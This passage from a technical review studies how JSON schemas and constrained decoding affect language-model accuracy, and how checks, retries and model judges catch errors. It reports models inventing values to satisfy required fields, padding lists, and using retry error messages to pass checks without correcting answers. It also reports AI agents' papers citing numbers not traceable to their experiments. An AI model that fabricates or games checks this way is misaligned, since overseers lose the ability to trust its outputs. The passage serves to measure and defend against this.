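Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON, a loss of 5.3 points before rounding. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Combining these results with those from a set of science questions gives p = 0.024, but Fan describes that analysis as exploratory, and the result is no longer significant when a third test is added. Leading models plausibly lose a little accuracy in JSON on the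 hardest problems they can solve, but these results don't establish it.

### Small models and tool calls

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) studied models with fewer than three billion parameters, small enough to run on cheap hardware or a user's own device. On simple generated problems, enforcing an answer-only schema raised the share of valid records from 61.5% to 100% but cut the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Some of the right answers given without the schema were malformed, and software can't use those, so the share of all answers that were both right and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. The schema's main effect was to raise the share of valid but wrong outputs from 49.5% to 88.9%, so errors that a parser would have caught now passed.

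In Ray's calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calls to a calendar tool. All the calls were valid whether the engine enforced the schema or the prompt only asked for JSON, but 48.0% were correct with enforcement, compared with 91.5% without it. When one user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the call made under enforcement had the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

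All 104 failures under enforcement had a wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. This suggests a fault in how this model and engine together write that one number, rather than a general loss of understanding, though Ray doesn't identify the cause. Enforcement doesn't always make small models' answers worse. SmolLM2-1.7B gave more right answers on the main problems with the schema enforced, because its unenforced JSON was so poor.

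In Verma's tool-call tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time without enforcement, and enforcing the schema didn't change how many were correct (55.5% for Llama, 54.5% for Mistral). For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised validity from 84.5% to 100% and correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks the gain came from calls that were already right but malformed. Llama lost 25 points on mathematics under enforcement but none on tool calls, possibly because choosing a tool takes less written working.

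The models differed more in whether they declined to call a tool when none was suitable. Qwen3-8B declined in 91.5% of such cases and Mistral in 46.0%. Enforcing a format can make models less likely to decline correctly. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) restricted the output of three small Qwen3 models to ten tool names and "None", in English and Korean. Compared with free generation, the restriction reduced correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly increased them in none. It also helped the models pick the right tool when one was needed.

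Janghoon Lee also points out that a grammar determines both which tokens are legal and where the output ends. To separate these effects, the study included a condition with no mask in which the output stopped after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score by 20.0 points and adding the mask raised it by 19.5, so comparing only free and constrained output would have shown almost no effect.

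*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a more drastic failure. When engineers switched on tool calling and a JSON schema together, the mask blocked the tokens that begin a tool call, and several models stopped using tools entirely.

In the contract record, "refer" plays much the same role as "None". Janghoon Lee's result suggests that even when the schema includes "refer", a small model may not choose it as often as it would have expressed doubt in free text.

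### Why the studies disagree

Several models appear in more than one of these studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-8B show how much a single model's results can vary with the set-up. The last column gives the change in accuracy from free form to JSON.

| Model | Study | Problems | Format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Lee and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Small schema, enforced | +3.0 |
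| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fan | Hardest competition mathematics | Small schema, requested | +4.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fan | Hardest competition mathematics | Large form, 8,192 tokens | −4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fan | Hardest competition mathematics | Large form, 2,048 tokens | −36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verma | School mathematics | JSON, enforced | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Lee and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Small schema, enforced | −15.6 |

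For Haiku, the size of the form and the token limit account for nearly the whole range of results. For Qwen3-8B, the most obvious difference is the difficulty of the problems, although the prompts and scoring also differed. Verma found that requesting a format barely made answers worse, but tested this on problems that the models could mostly solve anyway. Fan's results on GSM8K show the same pattern.

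In most of the large losses, the format reduced the working that the model did before it gave its answer. This happens when the answer field comes first, when the schema has no reasoning field, or when a long form uses up the token limit. Lee and colleagues found more direct evidence in about 110,000 pairs of replies. The formatted reply was shorter than the free one in 71% of pairs, and right answers turned wrong most often when the length changed the most, in either direction. The calendar errors don't fit this explanation, since that task needs hardly any working.

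Thinking mode, which lets a model reason before its visible reply, should therefore reduce the tax. Lee and colleagues, Verma, and Nguyen and colleagues all got their main results with thinking off. When Lee and colleagues turned it on for both free and formatted replies, the average effect of formatting ranged from a loss of three points to a gain of eight, depending on the model and task. Engineers who use current models with thinking on should expect a smaller tax on reasoning than in those main results.

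Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much accuracy the closed models released in autumn 2026 lose when a format is required. For open models, the loss seems to be shrinking. On the last-letter task with four names, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside enforced JSON and 71.0% when it could reason freely first. For Qwen3.5-27B, released in 2026, Nguyen and colleagues report 93.3% and 95.7% under the same two conditions. With eight names, the newer model scored 81.1% and 83.9%.

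A large schema doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy either. *Prove What You Can* (November 2026) used a large schema on logic problems, with each part beginning with a free-text reasoning field. Accuracy with this schema was within 0.1 points of a simple two-field format on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

### Judgements and prose

All these studies measure accuracy on questions with known answers, so they can't show how a format affects a judgement such as whether a liability cap is acceptable. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) comes closer by using questions with no wrong answer, such as "Name a color." Asking for JSON pushed the models as a group towards the most common answers. When they were asked to pick a word, the share of replies giving the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% to 64%. When asked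 for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. Enforcing the schema had almost no effect beyond that of asking for JSON.

Naming a colour is very different from assessing a contract, and only six of the 44 models changed significantly when tested individually. Still, the results show that a format can change a recent model's choice without producing anything an accuracy test would count as an error. A company could check for this by having its model assess the same contracts in both forms and comparing the verdicts.

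Requiring a format can make written work worse too. Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, and a judge model scored the results 5 to 16 points lower out of 100 than free-form writing. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the prose itself seems to have been worse. Thinking mode didn't reliably help. This is probably the most relevant evidence for a task like summarising a case file, but a LaTeX document needs much more markup than a single text field in a JSON record.

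### Reasoning first and formatting second

The usual remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it formats its answer. The simplest way is to put a reasoning field at the start of the schema, though on Anthropic's service that field must be marked as required. The model can also reason in free text and then switch to JSON within the same reply, which added fewer than 15 tokens in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Alternatively, the wrapper can make a second call to convert a free-text answer into a record, which nearly doubles the number of tokens.

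Fan measured how much of the lost accuracy returns when the model reasons freely and then formats:

share recovered = (reasoning first − both at once) / (free form − both at once)

GPT-4o mini scored 59.6% in free form, 37.4% when it reasoned and formatted at once, and 56.7% when it reasoned first and formatted afterward. Reasoning first therefore recovered 87% of the lost points. For Haiku it recovered about 80%, though some of that probably came from avoiding the token limit. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) had a one-billion-parameter model write a free draft and then constrained only the second pass. Its score on GSM8K rose from 15.2% to 39.0%.

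Lee and colleagues compared the second call with thinking mode on their six open models. The second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, while thinking mode improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11. Thinking mode gave the larger average gain, 9.2 points against 6.8, but the second call was less likely to lower accuracy.

The second pass adds the risk of changing the answer. Tam and colleagues found that conversion occasionally introduced errors, which slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3 8B. Nguyen and colleagues show a case where the change helped. A model correctly listed the last letters of four names as a, a, d and y, but then gave its final answer as "aaday". The schema allowed exactly four letters, so the constrained step produced the correct answer, "aady".

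The schema could help there only because the engineers knew how long the answer had to be. If the draft concludes that nobody can judge the liability cap without seeing the insurance policy, but the schema offers only "approve" and "reject", the second pass has to give a verdict that the draft didn't reach. A difference in wording can also lower accuracy. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but blocked those words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The prompt for the draft should therefore use the same set of answers as the schema, including one for uncertain cases.

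If the draft puts its answer in a predictable place, ordinary code can do the conversion instead of a model. Ray did this in the calendar test, where code repackaged the records that the model had written without enforcement and, as expected, accuracy stayed at 91.5%. When a model has to do the conversion, the wrapper can require the draft to end with the exact value and then compare that value with the one in the record. A match shows that the second pass copied the answer correctly, but the draft's answer may still be wrong.

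## Checking the values inside a valid record

A record can fit its schema and still contain wrong values, so a wrapper must check the values separately. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each finished record with a human-reviewed reference answer. The material was 5,000 sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, 209 PDF documents (including old scans) and 115 meeting transcripts. Every model received it as text, so the scores don't depend on how well a model reads images or understands speech.

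Their main measure is

value accuracy = values identical to the reference / all values in the reference

A record that breaks the schema scores zero. The table shows the best model for each kind of material.

| Material | Best model | Records that fit the schema | Value accuracy | Score with credit for overlapping words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| PDF documents | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
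| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

On the Wikipedia text, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its records had every value correct. In their test of very large schemas, Ferguson and colleagues found a wider gap in one domain, where 90% of outputs were valid but the pass rate was 12.5%.

Exact matching marks "United States" wrong where the reference has "American", and it compares lists by position, so one missing entry near the top can make every later entry wrong. The last column suggests that this strictness explains a good part of the low score on meetings. Other errors were real, such as a target market of "25 to 35" when the people in the meeting had said 15 to 35. Singh and colleagues also switched off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, and newer models have since replaced many of those they tested. Their company's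 own model, Interfaze-Beta, ranked sixth overall. The benchmark is good evidence that validity is a weak indicator of accuracy, and weaker evidence of how accurate a current model would be on a contract.

When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema with three models, on the meeting transcripts only, value accuracy changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. The gains seem to come from having fewer invalid records, which score zero. Dividing value accuracy by the share of valid records gives a rough accuracy for the valid ones alone, and this changes by less than a point for all three models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rises from 27.6% to 28.2%.

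### Designing a schema that exposes errors

Code can check only what a record contains, so the choice of fields limits which errors it can find. An engineer might change the contract record like this:

| Original field | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `notice_days`, a whole number | An amount and a unit (days, months or years) | Both parts are in the contract's own words, and code does the conversion |
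| `renewal_date`, required | A date or null, with a status of "found", "not stated" or "unclear" | A missing date no longer looks like one the model found |
| `liability_cap`, free text | Separate fields for the amount, the currency and the basis, such as a fixed sum or a year's fees | Code can test each claim on its own |
| `cap_acceptable`, yes or no | A reason, then "approve", "reject" or "refer" | The record can express doubt |

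Each value taken from the contract would also have a field for the sentence that supports it.

#### A way to leave a field empty

If a schema requires a field and has no option for a missing answer, a model without an answer has to invent one or break the schema. *PhantomFill* tested this with questions the model couldn't answer, such as how people had reacted to a post whose replies it couldn't see. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 trials when a JSON schema required one. When the schema also allowed null or "insufficient evidence", it never invented a reaction.

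The option helped other models much less. All nine open models in the test still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. An engineer can't assume that a model will use "unclear" because the schema includes it, but can easily test this by deleting the relevant clause from a few contracts and running the model on them again.

Closed lists of values are riskier than free text, because free text leaves room for a caveat. *PhantomFill* also gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, the model invented the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a list. It never invented a quotation, and instead wrote "no quote available" in the text field. Narrow types are still worth using because they make values easier to check, but each list needs a value for missing or unclear evidence. *Measuring the sensitivity of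 LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes a schema for hospital discharge summaries in which 17 fields each take one of three values for whether the note documents an event. With only yes and no, a reader couldn't distinguish an event that didn't happen from one that nobody wrote down.

Some prompts tell the model to invent values. One in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting records from images, tells the model to fill any required field it can't extract with the schema's default or, if there is none, the first value in the list of allowed values. With that prompt, if a contract schema had no default verdict and listed "approve" first, the model would enter "approve" for the liability cap whenever it couldn't reach a verdict.

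A minimum length for a list creates the same pressure. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open models to list items, such as the requests in an email, from 558 documents with known item counts. For documents with fewer items than the minimum, the share of lists that were too long rose from 34.5% with no minimum to 55.4% with the minimum stated in the prompt and 90.1% when the decoder enforced it. With an "N/A" option added to the enforced schema, 51.0% were still too long.

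In one of Barali and Paudel's examples, an email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence of background and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". Telling models that a shorter list was fine removed the padding effect on average, but they then missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% when the schema had no minimum. Barali and Paudel didn't test closed models, which may pad less. It still seems safest to leave out the minimum when the document determines how long the list should be.

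#### Units and separate claims

In the notice period example from the section on constrained decoding, the engine turned "3 months" into three days because the schema had no place for the unit. With separate fields for the amount and the unit, the model can copy both from the contract. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires explicit units. Its models read Chinese records of satellite vibration tests and fill in 76 fields, some of which control a later calculation. A measurement without a unit fails the first check, and the software never fills in a default.

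Separate claims are also easier to check. Code can compare a €500,000 cap with a year's fees if the amount has its own field, but not if it appears in a paragraph that also argues the cap is fair.

### What each check proves

The deterministic checks below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. A strong check on one field does not verify the others.

| Check | Contract example | What a pass proves | An error that passes |
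|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The notice period is between 1 day and 2 years | The value is plausible | 60 days instead of 90 |
| Rule between fields | The renewal date is after the start date | The values don't contradict each other | Both dates are a year late |
| Recomputation | The renewal date minus the notice period gives the last day to cancel | The arithmetic is right | The notice period is wrong in both places |
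| Lookup in a register | The supplier's number is in the company's accounts system | The number belongs to a real supplier | It belongs to another firm in the same group |
| Exact quotation | The quoted sentence is in the contract | The document contains those words | The sentence is about notice of a price rise |

A range check mostly catches values that are wrong by a factor of ten or more. It would have accepted the 180-minute meeting in Ray's calendar test, because some meetings last three hours.

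Rules between fields can be tighter, because one value sets the limits for another. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives examples for invoices: the line items should add up to the subtotal, and the invoice date should come before the due date. Wu and colleagues require the highest vibration response that a test allows to be between 1 and 20 times the strongest input. In their data the strongest input is 8 g and the response limit is 65 g, so the rule allows anything from 8 to 160 g. If the limit were wrongly recorded as 650 g, it would fail the check, but 56 g, with the digits swapped, would pass.

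Errors that affect all the values together can also pass such a rule. In one run, a model copied accelerations in metres per second squared but labelled them as g, which made every value 9.81 times too large. The limit became 637.7 g and the strongest input 78.5 g, so the limit was still about eight times the input. Wu and colleagues' other checks rejected the record.

How much a recomputation proves depends on the source of the number it is checked against. Recomputing the last day to cancel can't reveal a misread notice period, as Yin's scale showed, so it would be simpler to drop the date field and let code calculate the date. An invoice, however, prints its own total. If the extracted line items add up to that total, the model probably read them correctly, since a misread amount would normally make the sums differ. A few errors would still pass, such as swapping a quantity with a unit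 price.

A lookup brings in information from outside the document. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on invented legal citations, includes instructions to check first whether the case exists under the name given. If it doesn't, the whole citation counts as invented, and the quotations and the court's decision don't need checking. This order makes sense because the lookup takes little effort and catches the worst errors. However, it won't catch a citation that quotes a real case accurately but misstates what the court held.

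### How quotation checks fail

To check a quotation, software removes differences in spacing and searches the source for the same string. It can then test whether the quotation contains the value. If the model shortened the sentence with an ellipsis, the version by Wu and colleagues searches for each fragment and requires the fragments to appear in order.

Checking that each quotation appears in the source can catch far more than a list of allowed values does. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Jeff Wang (2026) had a model extract facts about roughly 410,000 species, such as the temperature each one needs, with a quotation for every value. Of 10.8 million candidate values, the software rejected 9.46% because the quotation wasn't in the source and 0.09% because the value or its field wasn't on the approved list. The model left another 37.47% blank, as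 its instructions allowed. Wang points out that a match doesn't show that the quotation supports the value. It also doesn't show that the value is true of the species, because the source was Wang's own encyclopedia, which another language model had written.

Wu and colleagues found a clear case of that second problem. Their records give 65 g as the response limit, but one model, Qwen-plus, also reported 65 g as the level at which operators must abort the test. The records contain no abort level, and the measurement files give 81.83 g and 129.69 g. When the model had to give a quotation, it sometimes quoted a real sentence that contained "65 g", so the general check accepted the value. To catch the error, they had to add a rule requiring any quotation for the abort level to contain words about aborting. They wrote such rules after looking at the models' errors, so the rules would probably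 catch fewer errors in new documents.

Contracts have many numbers that could end up in the wrong field. "30 days" might be the notice period, the payment term or the time allowed to fix a breach, and a quotation check would accept any of them as the notice period. In *VERDICT* (2026), a study of extracting data from chemistry articles, 231 of 235 extracted numbers appeared in the source article, but 15 of those were in the wrong field. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* suggests searching for a value near an expected label, such as "Amount Due:", which gives some evidence of what the number means.

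Quotation checks also reject many correct values. In Wu and colleagues' test, the checks removed 61 values, 53 of which were right. The model had usually shortened the quotation or left out the part with the value. Wu and colleagues recovered some of these by giving the model only the relevant part of the document and asking again for only the failed fields. Prose is even harder to check this way. Of 653 supporting passages in *VERDICT*, only 325 closely matched the article's wording, and 115 shared no eight-word sequence with it. A quotation check therefore works much better for a notice period than for the reason for approving a liability cap.

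Omissions also pass the quotation check, because the remaining entries still have real quotations. When Wu and colleagues deleted one of three test directions from a list, the quotations still matched. Of the checks on the text, only a comparison with another model's output caught the change. Comparing the record with the measurement files also caught it. Padding passes for a similar reason. In Barali and Paudel's study, when the prompt set a minimum number of entries, 46.6% of the extra entries that models listed were text from the document.

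Combining the checks worked well in the satellite study. Without them, 16 of 20 records led to exactly the same result as the reference record, three differed only by rounding, and one ran with wrong values. With the checks and repairs, all 20 matched. Wu and colleagues also inserted 16 errors into fields that the calculation uses, and the checks stopped every one. But all these records describe one test campaign, and its measurement files gave the software an independent source that most contracts don't have.

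### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, give the best measurements of how often a real value comes from the wrong place. They studied papers that AI agents had written about their own scientific experiments, in a benchmark that also released the agents' result files. Annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions and found that 211 were actual claims about results. A number counted as traceable if a result file gave that value for the quantity the paper described.

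Of the 211 claims, 158 were traceable and 53 weren't. Six of those 53 were missing from the files. The other 47 were in the files but belonged to something else. One paper reported a baseline's score as the new method's, and another gave 1.57 as a result when the only 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds. A check that only searched the files for the number accepted 50 of the 53 untraceable claims.

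Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number:

1. It takes a number from the paper with the surrounding text, or with its row label, column header and caption if it is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to that number, ignoring bulk data.
3. It scores how well the words in each entry's label and file path match the words around the number.
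4. It does the same for ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same context. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

If *C* is the set of words around the number and *E* the set of words that describe the entry, the score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator counts the words they share, and the denominator lowers the score of entries with long, general descriptions, which would otherwise match almost anything. In one paper, the sentence about an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry called `half_chain_entropy_bits` with a score of 0.38, and the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurs 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify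 the result.

The decoys protect against coincidental matches, because a made-up value could match some entry with a suitable label in a file full of similar numbers. The checker certified 18.9% of values constructed to be wrong without the decoy test, and 1.3% with it. The test did not help catch real numbers from the wrong experiment, but the word score did.

The checker accepted 7 of the 53 untraceable claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the annotators saw. It accepted 19 of the untraceable claims but was much better than the checker at recognising traceable ones. The next table covers the 129 claims that were not used to tune any of the methods, 94 of which were traceable.

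| Method | Claims accepted | Traceable among them | Share of the 94 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number is anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

Requiring both to accept removed five of the checker's six false accepts without losing any traceable claims the checker had accepted. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were traceable, but these were only about half of the traceable claims in the sample. The share would be lower in a whole paper, because the sample deliberately included extra claims that the checker had certified. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the checker certifies a little over a third of traceable claims.

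A claim that the checker doesn't certify is more likely to be traceable than not. In the submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues held back for the final test, annotators could trace 19 of the 31 claims the checker left uncertified. The researchers recommend sending such claims to a person instead of treating them as errors. The exact rates are uncertain because both annotators belong to the research team, and when one relabelled 20 claims without seeing the first labels, only 75% of the labels matched.

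Nobody seems to have tested this method on contracts, and it would need changes because contracts have headings and sentences instead of the labels found in result files, such as `half_chain_entropy_bits`. A wrapper could compare the field's name with the heading above the quotation, and use other periods in the same contract as decoys. For the notice period, "30 days" under "Termination" would score higher than "30 days" under "Payment". A correctly traced liability cap can still be too low, just as a certified number can come from a flawed experiment.

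### What retries do to accuracy

When a record fails a check, the obvious response is to run the model again until one passes. The effect follows from three numbers. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the check passes, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. On any attempt, the probabilities are

right and accepted: *a* = *tp*

accepted, right or wrong: *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

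The wrapper makes another attempt only if it rejected all the earlier ones, and each rejection has probability 1 − *s*. If the attempts are independent, the probability of accepting a right answer within *N* attempts is

*a* + (1 − *s*)*a* + … + (1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹*a* = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The probability of accepting any answer within *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ. Dividing the probability of accepting a right answer within *N* attempts by this leaves *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are right. This share doesn't depend on *N*, so retries produce more accepted answers without making them more accurate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same result for a system that collects all its attempts first and then picks one of the accepted answers at random.

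Suppose 80% of attempts are right, and the check passes every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. Then *a* = 0.80 and *s* = 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.86, so 93% of accepted answers are right, however many retries the wrapper allows. If the contract is harder and only 10% of attempts are right, the same check gives *a* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.37, so only 27% of accepted answers are right. An accepted record doesn't show which kind of contract it came from.

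Most workloads contain both kinds. The ordinary contracts usually pass on the first try, so the hard ones make up a growing share of what the wrapper retries. The table shows what happens to 100 contracts if 90 are like the first example and 10 are like the second.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Share of accepted that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 8.1 | 90.0% |
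| 2 | 94.3 | 83.7 | 10.6 | 88.8% |
| 3 | 97.3 | 85.5 | 11.7 | 87.9% |
| 10 | 99.9 | 86.4 | 13.5 | 86.5% |

The second attempt is useful, adding 10.7 right records and 2.5 wrong ones. The next eight attempts add more wrong records than right ones in total. If one wrong record does as much harm as four right ones do good, two attempts give the best result in this example. A wrapper that stops after two attempts sends about six contracts to a person, most of them hard.

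In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in programming tasks, where incomplete tests let some faulty programs through. The share of false accepts rose with the number of attempts. When a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts at all. Those models are old and the exact limits won't carry over, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any model and any imperfect check.

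Some problems can be much harder for a model than others. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. Using the measured success rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, a model with an average accuracy of 80% on contracts could fail nearly every attempt on one group of them.

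A better check helps more than extra attempts. If the check passed 10% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise from 93% to 98% on the ordinary contracts and from 27% to 53% on the hard ones. Running the same deterministic check twice makes no difference, because it gives the same result each time.

The formula also assumes that a retry is a fresh attempt. If the wrapper sends back the error message, the model may use it to satisfy the check without correcting the answer. Barali and Paudel tested this on lists that were shorter than the schema's minimum, many of them because the document had nothing more to list. Before the retry, 10.0% of these lists from Qwen3.5-9B had more entries than the document had items. After one retry with the validation error, 69.0% did. Kimi K3's share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%.

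Error messages work better when the document contains the answer. In the satellite study, the second request for only the failed fields corrected the record that had the wrong units, and the new values passed every check. If the notice period is missing, the error message should therefore ask for the sentence that states it and say that null is acceptable if there isn't one.

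## Using a second model as the checker

Code can confirm that a quoted sentence is in the contract, but not that the sentence is about cancelling rather than a price rise. For checks that depend on meaning, engineers often use a model checker, a language model that judges another model's output. The wrapper sends it the value under review, the relevant part of the source and one narrow question, such as "Does this sentence say how far ahead the company must cancel to stop the renewal?" The checker returns a verdict, usually with a short reason. The wrapper then accepts the value, requests a correction or sends the value to a person.

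### One grade or a list of criteria

The simplest request is for an overall grade, such as a score out of ten for a summary. But nothing fixes what a seven means, so two checkers can read the same summary alike and still grade it differently. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replaced such scores with a checklist for each question, fixed before any grading:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

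The correlation between different model judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The benchmark hasn't yet compared the judges with human experts, so they could still have agreed on a wrong reading.

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with human labels on texts that a model had written for the job site Indeed. GPT-4.1-mini either answered one overall question or worked through a series of sub-checks, in which it listed the claims in the text, checked each against the source and combined the results.

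| What the checker judged | Accuracy with one overall question | Accuracy with sub-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the text makes claims about the job seeker | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| Whether those claims are accurate | 80.5% | 88.1% |
| Whether the skills it mentions are relevant | 79.2% | 89.2% |
| Whether it overpromises | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Whether the job details are accurate | 95.6% | 82.1% |
| Whether it is logically plausible | 100% | 91.4% |

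Qi and colleagues attribute the two drops to outdated labels, because the sub-checks were stricter than the rules the labellers had followed. A review confirmed 67 outdated labels, which would explain at most about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

A criterion can also be as vague as a grade. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), models applied a checklist to published studies. Their agreement with a human ranged from about 10% on one question to nearly 100% on others, and the researchers used the questions with the lowest agreement to decide what to reword. In the contract task, "Is the cap reasonable?" leaves as much open as a score out of ten, whereas a checker can look in the contract for the answer to "Does the cap also cover data breaches?"

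### How accurate the checkers are

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models apply one criterion at a time. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with a finished piece of work, a criterion and a human label for whether the work meets it. The work is a research report in 1,615 items and a coding run in the other 843. The reports average 7,100 tokens, and the coding runs, which are full records of an AI agent's messages and tool calls, average 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the rest.

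The benchmark scores judges by

balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria accepted + share of unmet criteria rejected) / 2

averaged over four categories of criteria. A judge that always says yes scores 50%, even though 83% of the coding criteria were met.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
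| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Human labellers | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models came close to the human labellers. If anything, the comparison favours the humans, because the final labels differ from theirs only where the two groups disagreed.

On research reports, judges were better at checking format than logic or facts. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic. On coding runs, judges were weakest at checking tool use and compliance with project rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0% when checking whether the agent had done the requested task, but 72.1% when checking how it had used its tools.

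Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of error. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example, the criterion was whether an assistant had kept its hidden instructions secret. The assistant refused to paste a secret key but gave the hidden rule as its reason. The judge detected the refusal and passed the response.

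The checker's prompt also affects its score. Every tested model scored lower when one call contained four or five coding criteria than when it contained one, often by 10 points or more. On research reports, grouping criteria made small and mixed differences. Telling the checker to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that works for one checker may not suit another.

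These scores apply to questions with a settled answer, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on personal preference or missing information. They would have removed "Is this liability cap acceptable?" for both reasons.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

Suppose the writer, the model that fills in the record, errs on 10% of contracts and the checker misses 20% of errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss any error, 10% × 20% = 2% of contracts get through with an error. Now suppose half of the writer's errors come from a weakness the checker shares, such as overlooking amendments at the end of a contract. The checker misses all of those errors, which affect 5% of contracts. It misses 20% of the remaining errors, which adds 1%, so 6% of contracts get through with an error.

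With *e* for the writer's error rate, *b* for the share of errors in the blind spot and *m* for the share of other errors that the checker misses,

errors let through = *e* × (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*)

Halving *m* to 10% halves the first result, from 2% to 1%, but only lowers the second from 6% to 5.5%. Testing the checker only on errors outside the blind spot would also be misleading, because it would give a miss rate of 20% when the checker misses 60% of this writer's errors.

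Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that doesn't need a sharply defined blind spot. Two models judge the same false claims and accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of them, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Then

share both accept = *p₁p₂* + *ρ* × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)) × √(*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% when their errors are unrelated and 8.8% when *ρ* is 0.3.

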